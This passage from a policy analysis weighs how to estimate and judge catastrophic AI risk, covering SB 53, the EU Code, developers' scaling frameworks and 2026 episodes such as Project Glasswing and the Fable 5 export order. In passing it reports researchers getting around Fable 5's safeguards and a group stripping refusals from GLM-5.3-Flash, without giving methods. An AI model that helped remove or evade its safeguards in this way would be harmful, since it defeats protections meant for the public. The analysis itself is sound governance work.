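The joint risk varies almost eightfold even though no individual estimate changes. Reporting only the 0.09 percent figure would give a false impression of precision.

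*Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* projects 19 indicators of growth and decline to 2075 and finds that the world would recover within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event. But if three to five catastrophes coincide and a "modest interaction effect" makes them worsen one another, the economic decline puts humanity on a path to extinction. This result depends on the interaction effect, which is assumed, so the model shows what would follow from that assumption but not how likely extinction is.

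*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* gives a less extreme example. It estimates that if AI enabled another 10 percent of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and other tests also gave worrying results, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.1 to 0.6 percent. The paper equates this rise to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, or $120 billion in damage, which implies about 2 million deaths per epidemic. If the average were 200,000, the same rise would mean 1,000 expected deaths a year. The number of deaths per epidemic therefore needs as much scrutiny as AI's effect on the probability.

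### Updating after an incident or a quiet period

An estimate should change as evidence arrives. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends treating experts' probabilities as degrees of belief and revising them with Bayes' rule:

```
new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the risk is high ÷ chance of it if the risk is low)
```

Suppose an assessor thinks a new open-weight model is equally likely to have raised the rate of a certain attack from one every ten years to one a year or to have left it unchanged.

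| Evidence | Chance that the rate is one a year |
|---|---|
| none yet | 50% |
| one month without an attack | 48% |
| one year without an attack | 29% |
| exactly one attack in a year | 80% |

A month with no observed attacks, like the one after GLM-5.3's release, should barely change the estimate, but a year should change it a good deal, provided that attackers had access to the model throughout and that somebody would have noticed an attack. If defenders spent the year fixing flaws, the absence of attacks may be due to their work and could end when they stop.

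When one catastrophe occurs, the estimates for the others should also change. In the example with a common cause, a catastrophe raises the probability that this is a bad year from 10 to 55 percent. The chance of each remaining catastrophe in the same year then rises from 1 to about 3.3 percent.

Deciding in advance what a result would mean makes it harder to explain the result away afterwards. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters what they would conclude if a future laboratory trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. They said they would double their estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak. After seeing the actual trial, most slightly lowered their forecasts for 2028, and the forecasts moved closer together. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so their closer agreement is not independent confirmation.

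### The case for refusing to give numbers

Some critics think that nobody should assign probabilities to such catastrophes. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where the odds are known, from uncertainty, where people can list the possible events but not their probabilities. In 2020 John Kay and Mervyn King described a radical uncertainty in which people cannot even list the events. Carpenter and colleagues argue that frontier AI is often in this position. Regulators assessing a new drug already know what liver damage looks like and need to find out how often the drug causes it, but nobody has a complete list of the harms AI could cause. People also tend to judge the future only by what has already happened, which Carpenter and colleagues call the Lucretius problem.

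People can also misuse an estimate. Officials may repeat "21 percent" without the range or the definition, and a company may keep commissioning estimates until one falls below a limit.

The main reply is that vague words are harder to check than numbers. Murray and colleagues point out that a forecast of "significantly" more damage is almost impossible to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the yearly figures do not change, the modellers have to look for the mistake. Numbers also show where two people who both call the risk "high" disagree. One may expect more attackers and the other more damage per attack.

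Carpenter and colleagues argue that having underwriters price detailed scenarios also restrains excessive pessimism, because the detail exposes implausible steps that would go unnoticed in a vague fear. They do not conclude that assessors should give up on numbers.

As critics argue, nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that nobody has imagined, so assessors should list such catastrophes as an unquantified risk instead of adding an arbitrary percentage. For a scenario that people can describe, a wide range is more useful than no estimate, as long as the assessor does not claim more precision than the evidence allows. American aviation rules require certain catastrophic failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, and regulators can check such a limit against data from a great deal of flying. Nobody has comparable experience of AI-assisted epidemics, so an estimate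 of "between 0.1 and 1 percent a year" reflects the uncertainty better than "0.6 percent".

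## Deciding whether the added risk is acceptable

Suppose an assessor concludes that a new model would raise the yearly chance of a large cyber attack from 1 to 1.2 percent. Deciding whether that increase is acceptable requires a limit and a rule about what to compare the new risk with. California, the European Union and the leading developers all have tests for this decision, but none of the tests described here sets a maximum probability of catastrophe.

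### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people" or to property damage or loss above $1 billion (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Serious injuries to 51 people would meet this threshold even if no one died, though summaries such as the one by Brookings often mention only deaths.

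The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This definition excludes a crash in AI shares. It also excludes a thousand ransomware attacks that cost $2 million each, because no single incident comes near the limit, even though the total damage is $2 billion. If a criminal directs an attack and uses the model only to write the exploit, the cyberattack clause may not apply, because a person is supervising.

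The figure of 50 people was a political choice. An earlier draft, which a California Assembly committee analysed, set it at 100.

These figures determine which risks a developer has to assess, but a model that poses such a risk can still be legal to release. The main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five to eight companies by Brookings' count. Each must publish a safety framework, with thresholds it chooses itself, and follow it. The fine for breaking the framework is at most $1 million per violation (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*), or 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for the smallest company covered.

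California's legislators acknowledged in the law's opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most advanced general-purpose models to manage "systemic risk". They can comply by signing a Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as voluntary. The code's safety chapter, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, allows a signatory to proceed with a model only "if the systemic risks stemming from the model are determined to be acceptable".

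The company itself decides whether the added risk is acceptable. It defines measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, and explains why staying within its criteria keeps the risk acceptable. It must also leave a safety margin, for instance because its tests may have missed some of what the model can do. The EU's AI Office receives the reasoning, so a regulator can at least challenge it.

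The definition of systemic risk includes only risks specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would be covered. This spares small companies a lot of paperwork, but it also means that a dangerous capability could stop counting as systemic once the most advanced models have surpassed it, which is also when many more people can use it.

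### Developers' own thresholds

Reaching a capability threshold in a company's framework usually triggers stronger safeguards but does not by itself rule out release. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach "the Critical level of cybersecurity capability" (*Safety overview*, 2026), with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. With the right tools, a model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

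The thresholds may soon change. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra might reach this level, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version of 8 July 2026) calls for a strong argument that a model is safe for models that "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make biological or chemical weapons. The company chose this approach because it found detailed lists of required controls too rigid.

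Companies also define catastrophe very differently. Anthropic uses the word for harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack as costly as NotPetya would exceed California's property-damage threshold tenfold but fall far short of either company's definition. Both companies address the legal definitions in separate documents (OpenAI's is its *Frontier Governance Framework*), so an assessor has to check which document a claim of "acceptable" risk refers to.

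Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of twelve developers against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because its thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable definition. The scores cover only written commitments, so a company may be more careful than its score suggests. Anthropic has also rewritten its policy since the scoring.

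Some important developers had no framework to score. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) lists frameworks for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI but none for DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba Cloud, which make some of the strongest open-weight models.

### How small steps add up

Any test of added risk needs a baseline. Suppose a rule allows a release if it adds no more than 5 percent to the existing risk, and five releases each add 2 percent to whatever risk they find. Setting the initial risk at 100 gives:

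| Release | Risk afterwards | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 102.0 | 2% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 104.0 | 2% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 106.1 | 2% | 6.1% |
| 4 | 108.2 | 2% | 8.2% |
| 5 | 110.4 | 2% | 10.4% |

All five releases pass if the baseline is reset after each one, but the third fails if the baseline stays at 100. If the initial risk is an expected loss of $10 billion a year, the five releases together add $1.04 billion, although none adds more than about $216 million. Ten developers that each release four models a year, with each model raising the risk by 2%, would more than double it within the year (1.02⁴⁰ ≈ 2.2), and every release would pass if the baseline were reset each time.

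A fixed baseline should hold the set of available models constant and let the rest of the world change. The assessor estimates today's risk with all available models, then today's risk with only those available on the starting date, and takes the difference. This is better than comparing today's total risk with last year's, because other changes can hide the models' effect. If hospitals improve their backups, for example, the total risk can fall even while new models push it up.

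When developers assess near-identical models separately, they can miss the risk that the models add together. Suppose two developers are each about to publish an open-weight model with the same dangerous skill. Either model alone would raise the yearly chance of an attack from 1 to 1.5 percent, and the second would add nothing because attackers need only one. If each developer assumes that the other will publish, each can correctly calculate that its own release adds no risk. Both then publish, and neither has counted the half-percentage-point rise in risk.

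One solution, from game theory, is the Shapley value, which averages a participant's contribution over every order in which the participants could have acted. Here each developer adds 0.5 points if it goes first and nothing if it goes second, so each is responsible for 0.25 points, and the shares add up to the whole increase. The Shapley value divides responsibility but doesn't predict what would happen if one developer held back.

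The added risk also depends on how soon an equivalent open model would appear anyway. If one is certain to appear in four months, publishing now adds only four months of risk, or about 0.17 percentage points in this example (0.5 × 4/12). But it takes away four months that defenders could have used to fix flaws. Publishing may also make the later model arrive sooner, if its developer learns from the published model's weights or trains on its answers. A developer that says "someone else will do it anyway" should therefore estimate when that would happen if it did not publish.

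### What companies may do when a rival goes first

OpenAI has a clause saying it "may adjust" its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first rigorously confirm that the risk landscape had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared.

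The condition about overall risk is a marginal test, so it has the moving-baseline weakness unless OpenAI also fixes a starting date. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival helps less than it seems to, because a company can meet it and still weaken its safeguards each time the rival does. The same weakening could also add much more risk than the rival's release did if, for example, OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and the rival has a million.

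Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy committed it to reduce the risk from its models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and some of its commitments depend on competitors. Two of these commitments concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automating AI research.

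| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can show strong safety measures | match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary |
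| a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table has no row for a competitor with a comparable model and weak safeguards, the situation diffusion tends to produce. In cases the table doesn't cover, Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing but does not promise to. If it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it has to publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, what benefits it expects and what it has done to encourage regulation. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally decide, but if the argument about its small share plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve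 the risk report.

These conditions govern procedure and do not cap the risk. But the policy does require Anthropic to estimate the absolute risk that remains after its safeguards, and to admit when that risk is significant even if Anthropic's marginal contribution is small. Readers can then see the total risk, which a purely marginal test would not show.

Meta's 2025 framework builds a comparison with other models into its highest risk threshold, which applies to a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. This threshold becomes harder to reach as other models gain the same ability. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve companies measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry.

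The two sets of public rules treat existing models differently. SB 53 excludes information that is available in similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer therefore need not count information that is in a textbook, but must count it if the only other source is an open-weight model. For information, the baseline is thus a world without foundation models. The rule is weak where people have posted AI answers online, because a developer could argue that the posts are now a public source.

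The EU Code reduces some duties, such as outside testing, for a model that is no more capable or risky than a "safe reference model". A rival's open-weight model will rarely qualify as the reference, because the signatory must know its inner workings well and the model must normally have passed a full assessment (models on the market before the Code came out are exempt from the assessment). But signatories may disregard minor increases in capability, and the Code does not require them to keep the same reference for later releases, so small increases could still add up over several releases.

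The Code explicitly uses a moving baseline for theft. A company need not meet the Code's security commitment for a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of a model that anyone can download. This is reasonable if the open model is also better at whatever makes the closed one dangerous, since a thief could download the open model instead.

### Should a developer answer only for what it changes?

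The first argument for judging a model by its marginal risk is that if withholding it would prevent no attacks, doing so deprives customers and defenders of its benefits without protecting anyone. Anthropic also argues that if careful developers pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace of AI development, and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

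A limit on total risk can also produce absurd results. Suppose the limit is a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe and existing models have already raised the chance to 2 percent. A strict rule would then block a new model that helps defenders and lowers the chance to 1.8 percent.

The argument for judging all available models together is that the harm to victims depends on the total risk. A series of individually defensible decisions can lead to a risk that nobody would have approved at the start, as in the five releases, because the marginal test sets no limit on the total. The test also favors developers that go second, since a developer that waits for a reckless rival to release first faces a weaker test than the rival did. Every developer therefore has some reason to hope that another will go first.

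Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object to companies choosing the limit at all. They accuse AI companies of using a supposed arms race to justify accepting more risk. They cite Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that a technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Starr worked during an actual arms race and still proposed a fixed upper bound for nuclear power, of 100 deaths a year per million people, which would not rise if a competitor built a more dangerous reactor.

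Opinion on Anthropic's change divides along similar lines. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator thezvi criticises the company for no longer promising to withhold potentially unsafe models if someone else has released one first. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that honesty about constraints is better than a commitment the company would not keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

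Marginal risk is the better measure for judging what one developer would achieve by refusing to release a model, while total risk is better for judging whether the industry as a whole is acceptably safe. A small marginal risk does not show that the total is acceptable, so an assessor should report the risk added since a fixed date alongside the risk added by the latest release. When the total passes the limit, a body with authority over all the developers has to act, because no single company can bring the total back down.

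### Whether the rules cover interactions

SB 53 lists ten subjects that a developer's framework must cover, and interactions between risks are not among them. Under the EU Code, however, signatories identifying systemic risks consider, among other characteristics, whether a risk "can trigger other systemic risks or chain reactions". They must also judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, in addition to each risk separately.

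But the Code does not require anyone to estimate how much one crisis raises the probability of another. Although it calls for "state of the art" modelling, Jackson and colleagues point out that it does not specify which methods meet that standard, and that current methods cannot handle so many interacting variables. The Code gives economic effects even less attention. It lists "economic security" among examples of risks that companies should consider, but the four risks every signatory must assess are weapons, loss of control, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation.

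Anthropic's policy requires an overall risk assessment but doesn't specify how to combine the separate risks. Anthropic comes closest to recognising a common cause of these risks in its threshold for automated AI research, where it warns that faster AI progress could make all the other threats develop very quickly. It considers this threshold crossed if AI plausibly doubles the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much progress as two years would have before.

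A company can pass a separate test for each risk even if a common cause makes several catastrophes more likely to happen together. A regulator could partly address this without waiting for better risk models by requiring developers to list which of their assessed risks a single release would raise together, and which emergency services would have to respond to more than one of them.

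## Choosing between slowing the spread and preparing for it

A government that finds the total risk too high can try to keep a dangerous capability from spreading, or it can assume the capability will spread and prepare by making attacks less harmful. Most governments will do some of both. They have to decide how much each month of delay is worth and how to use that time.

### The case for restricting access

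Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, want governments to keep dangerous AI from terrorists, as they do with enriched uranium. Sellers of advanced chips would need a licence that names the buyer, inspectors would check that the chips stay where they should, and the chips could report their location and shut down if smuggled. Developers would protect their model weights against terrorists and disloyal employees, but not against the strongest states. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think protecting against those states would take years and drive away foreign researchers. Companies would also check the identity of customers who need dangerous knowledge for legitimate work, and would be partly liable if someone used their model to cause great harm.

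Hendrycks and his co-authors think that publishing a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing it to a rival state, because terrorists could then use it and nobody could take it back. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of models as capable as an expert virologist. That limit would be difficult to define, and a test score alone would be a poor way to set it. Mythos 5.1 scored far above the average expert on a virology test, yet made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

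Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, objects that a terrorist needs a fixed level of capability, not the best model. Governments can feasibly restrict frontier models because few companies can afford to train them. But the cost of reaching any fixed level keeps falling, so restricting that level means watching more and more people. For example, if the computation needed for a dangerous capability halves every eight months, a rule that covers clusters of 10,000 chips today would have to cover clusters of 1,250 in two years and about 150 in four. Toner compares this to a world in which a bomb needed less uranium every year, until inspectors had to watch anyone with enough soil.

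Toner suggests instead using the adaptation buffer, the time between a capability's first demonstration and its wide availability, to prepare. Governments could lengthen it by delaying open releases or forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier. Bernardi and colleagues divide the preparations into three kinds: making harmful use harder, stopping it from succeeding, and limiting the damage if it does. For attacks on infrastructure, their examples include better intruder detection, networks for sharing threat information, and plans for rapid repair.

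The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Hendrycks and colleagues say that nonproliferation is a temporary measure that gives society time to become more resilient. Toner supports short delays, and finds that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. They mainly disagree about how intrusive controls should become as a capability gets cheaper.

Toner also admits that preparation may fail if AI advances very quickly or if a new technique suddenly improves models that are already public. GLM-5.3, which Z.ai made by training GLM-5.2's base model further, shows that the second worry is realistic. If someone publishes such a technique after the weights are public, defenders may get no buffer.

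Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, are more worried about what governments would do to enforce a ban. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm occurs, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A serious attempt to stop the spread of AI would require controlling open-weight models and perhaps paid access, and governments might want similar powers over the next technology. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and investigated a programmer for releasing some. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

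Kapoor and Narayanan point out that programs for finding software flaws have outperformed people at some tasks for years, and that defenders benefited from having them freely available. This precedent applies less well to the newest models, which can also turn flaws into working attacks. Kapoor and Narayanan do not reject every restriction, however. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time, and they regard export controls on chips as a modest measure.

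Their explanation of why governments neglect resilience is persuasive. An official can restrict one company with a single order, but protecting thousands of hospitals and water companies takes legislation, money and years of cooperation between agencies. Officials may therefore prefer the restriction even when it does less good.

### Three restrictions in 2026

| Restriction | What people had to wait for | How long | Who had access meanwhile |
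|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | a public model of the Mythos class, with safeguards | 63 days | about 50 organisations, later about 200 |
| US export-control order | the return of Fable 5 | 19 days | no customers |
| Z.ai's delay | GLM-5.3's weights | 11 days | selected security partners |

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it gave the model only to organisations that could use it to secure important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Constellation Research's *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026) lists Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the first partners. This period of restricted access ended after 63 days with the release of Fable 5, but attackers had to wait longer for a model they could run without safeguards, until Z.ai released GLM-5.3's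 weights 140 days after the announcement. Z.ai needed time to catch up anyway, but Anthropic's restriction kept most attackers from using Mythos Preview in the meantime.

Defenders found flaws much faster than maintainers could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May the company had disclosed 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, or 14 percent. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, had asked the company to slow down. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that figure probably excludes those still unpatched.

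Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust its figures without releasing the details. Anthropic says that publishing details before users have installed the fixes would put them at risk, and that maintainers were still early in the 90 days they normally get before a flaw becomes public. Both points are reasonable, but 90 days is a large part of a 140-day buffer. A flaw reported after 27 May could still be unfixed at GLM-5.3's release even if maintainers met the deadline.

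Companies that fixed their own code were much faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's security product patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model. This suggests that paying more people to check and fix open-source code could help as much as giving more of them the strongest model.

Power, water and health organisations mostly had to wait for a second group of about 150 partners, which Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 2 June. They then had at most 84 days before Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, a similar model to Anthropic's. At the time of the announcement, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

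Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Three days later, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order requiring Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company complied by shutting off both models for every customer, because it had no reliable way to check nationality.

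The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, called the problem grave and said Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model, while Anthropic said the researchers had found only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 had found the same flaws in its tests. If that is right, the order did little to keep this ability from attackers, who could use one of the other models.

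The order did more harm to defenders. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department let about 100 American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June. Foreign partners had to wait longer. The European Union was offered access to Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiation, and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The Next Web's *100 cybersecurity experts say banning Fable 5 hurts defenders more than hackers* reports that about 100 security professionals signed an open letter against the order. In Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026), a technology industry source said foreign customers would be less willing to commit to American AI if the government could switch it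 off.

The order also had some benefits. Before the government lifted it on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, although it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models and began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating the severity of such failures. None of these improvements required 19 days without the model, unless Sacks is right that Anthropic had refused to act without an order.

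This intervention was extraordinary by all three of Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. The government acted before any known attack, the main burden fell on the developer and its customers, and the government imposed the order by letter, with immediate effect and no public consultation. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but notes that nobody had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model before, and that it is unclear whether using a model remotely counts as an export. The Center for American Progress argues that the order turned a voluntary testing scheme into licensing in practice.

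When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously justified such a delay publicly on safety grounds (via eWeek). The weights came out three days early, on 25 August, according to Noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

The stronger safeguards probably did little to stop a determined attacker, because people who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI had warned about GLM-5.2. The software developer jyn reports that another group soon published a version of the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash with its refusals removed. Giving security partners early access was more useful, but 11 days is less than the two weeks that maintainers needed on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview.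 The delay barely inconvenienced ordinary users, though, so a delay of two or three months would be worth trying next time. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of exploiting flaws.

### How long defence takes

AISI measured a cyber lag of four to seven months, which is long enough to prepare some defences but far too short for others. The table applies the same lag to the other dangers, for which the evidence is weaker.

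| Defence | Time needed | Are four to seven months enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a browser and update most copies | days to weeks | yes |
| Update a company's office computers | one to two weeks after the fix | yes |
| Fix one serious open-source flaw | two weeks on average, often up to 90 days | yes |
| Fix thousands of open-source flaws | depends on how many people can check and patch them | not with today's volunteers |
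| Update routers and phones | weeks to months | usually |
| Update or replace industrial equipment | 18 months to 5 years for some updates, 10 to 15 years for replacement | no |
| Make banks prove they can recover | two to three years | no |
| Introduce a new limit on bank borrowing | about eight years last time | no |
| Develop a vaccine | target of 100 days, 326 days for COVID-19 | only for some preparation, because the clock starts with the outbreak |

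The figures for industrial equipment reflect how seldom it stops. A nuclear reactor usually shuts down for refuelling every 18 to 24 months, and parts of an oil refinery can run for about five years between major overhauls. In SecureWorld's *Alert*, John Gallagher of Viakoo, which sells security tools for connected devices, expects cheap attack tools to do the most damage to such equipment and to older cameras and door controls, because owners often don't know which devices they have and seldom update them.

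For a known defence, an assessor can estimate the gap as:

```
months of exposure = months the defence needs − (months of warning + capability lag)
(zero if the result is negative)
```

Suppose a water company needs 36 months to replace its control system and starts when a frontier model first demonstrates the dangerous capability. If an openly released model has the same capability four months later, the company is exposed for 32 months. Delaying open release by three months would reduce this to 29 months. Without that delay, a reliable forecast that let the company start a year earlier would reduce it to 20. For a defence that takes six months, the three-month delay would remove the whole two months of exposure. Delay is therefore most valuable when a defence is nearly ready, while slow defences need an earlier start and temporary protection, such as disconnecting the control system from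 the internet.

Vaccines are different because nobody can finish one before knowing which pathogen to target. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international group that funds vaccine research, aims to have a vaccine ready for first authorisation within 100 days of identifying a new threat. The first fully tested COVID-19 vaccine was authorised 326 days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and it took about another year to give more than half of the world's population a first dose. A 100-day vaccine would be a great improvement, but it would not necessarily fit inside the four-month adaptation buffer, because the 100 days start only once the threat is identified and end before most people are vaccinated. During the buffer, governments can test prototypes, reserve factories and stockpile protective equipment.

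Protective equipment matters because an outbreak grows while people wait. If cases double every ten days, 100 cases become about 100,000 in 100 days. If masks, tests and isolation lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, the same 100 cases become about 3,200 in that period.

These differences are a good reason to restrict biological capabilities for longer than cyber ones. Almost every organisation with a computer needs to find its own software flaws, but relatively few people need detailed help with dangerous viruses, and companies can check who they are. Biological defences also take longer to put in place, and deaths are irreversible, whereas a bank can restore its files from a backup. Long restrictions on cyber capabilities are harder to justify because they also keep those capabilities from people who could be fixing flaws.

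### Protection that works whoever has the model

**Screening DNA orders.** Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a good reason to want it. This check applies at the materials stage of a weapons project, whether the buyer learned what to order from a closed model, an open one or a textbook. Members of an industry association that screen voluntarily are often said to have about 80 percent of the market, but the share of dangerous orders they would stop could be lower, because a careful attacker would look for a supplier that does not screen. An American framework from 2024 told federally funded researchers to buy from suppliers that screen, but it did not cover anyone spending private money. A rule requiring every supplier to screen would be much stronger.

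Screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025 researchers led by Microsoft showed that AI-redesigned versions of dangerous proteins could get past screening software. After an update, the software caught about 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. Updating software that suppliers already use is easier than introducing screening after an attack. However, screening does not stop someone from taking a pathogen from nature or stealing one from a laboratory.

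**Containing a network breach.** An organisation can divide its network so that an intruder who gets into one part cannot easily reach the rest. Suppose a hospital group has 1,000 machines and an intruder can reach all of them from any one. If the group divides them into ten equal parts, and the intruder has a 10 percent chance of getting into each of the other nine, the average breach affects 190 machines. If better AI raises that chance to 50 percent, the average is 550, still below the original 1,000. Unlike patching, dividing the network also protects against flaws that nobody has found yet.

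Jyn also recommends testing backups and practising restarting everything from nothing. For critical equipment, jyn would require someone to install updates in person, so that an attacker could not send a false update remotely. Updating in person is slower, so it suits a power station with few other outside connections better than an office with thousands.

A bank can plan for recovery by keeping a protected copy of its accounts, alongside the stand-in service for essential functions that Bailey described to Parliament. Under international guidance from 2016, payment and settlement systems should plan to resume critical operations within two hours. Two hours is a good target for a technical fault, but checking the records after an attack may take longer.

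New rules take years to implement. British regulators gave firms three years, from March 2022 to March 2025, to show they could keep important services within acceptable limits during severe disruption. A similar European Union law took two years to apply. It requires the most important firms to undergo realistic simulated attacks at least every three years. jyn wants these tests to be more frequent. With a lag of four to seven months, attackers could gain five to nine rounds of new frontier capabilities between tests three years apart.

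**Limits on leverage.** Leverage is the use of borrowed money to hold more assets than an investor could otherwise afford. Suppose a fund holds £100 million in assets, and a fall in AI shares costs it £5 million. If it wants to keep the same ratio of assets to its own money, the amount it has to sell depends on that ratio:

| Fund's own money before the fall | Ratio of assets to own money | Assets it has to sell after the fall |
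|---|---|---|
| £25 million | 4 | £15 million |
| £10 million | 10 | £45 million |

The more indebted fund has to sell three times as much after the same loss, which pushes prices down further for everyone else. A limit on leverage would reduce these sales whether the initial fall in prices came from a cheap rival AI model, a cyber attack or higher interest rates. International rules require banks to have capital of at least 3 percent of their total exposures, but this rule doesn't apply to hedge funds. Regulators should tighten limits while markets are calm, because tightening them during a crash would force funds to sell when prices are already falling.

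None of these measures requires a government to know who has a model, but somebody has to pay for them. Jyn notes that the White House's order on AI security is voluntary and unfunded, and suggests starting with grants for hospitals and local governments.

### Who gets the tools

Once a defender has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can withdraw it. A hospital that relied on Fable 5 lost access to it on a Friday evening in June, while one running its own model could have kept working. Defenders can also use a downloaded model to examine confidential records or an attacker's code without sending them to another company. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* describes a Z.ai programme that scans open-source projects for their maintainers, which helps people who lack the hardware or time to run a model themselves.

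The same low cost helps attackers. Jyn estimates that the hardware to run GLM-5.3-Flash costs $5,000 to $15,000, but still opposes banning the model's weights because copies would reappear on file-sharing sites. Jyn also opposes a complete ban on the strongest closed models because defenders would lose their best tools. Jyn's preferred compromise is to give those models to approved organisations, as Anthropic and OpenAI do.

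But whoever decides which organisations get access gains power over everyone else. Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced cyber tools. Glasswing had room for about 200 organisations, at most 0.1 percent of that number. Several of its first partners are among the world's largest technology companies. A small cloud company outside the group has to compete with them for customers while defending itself with weaker tools.

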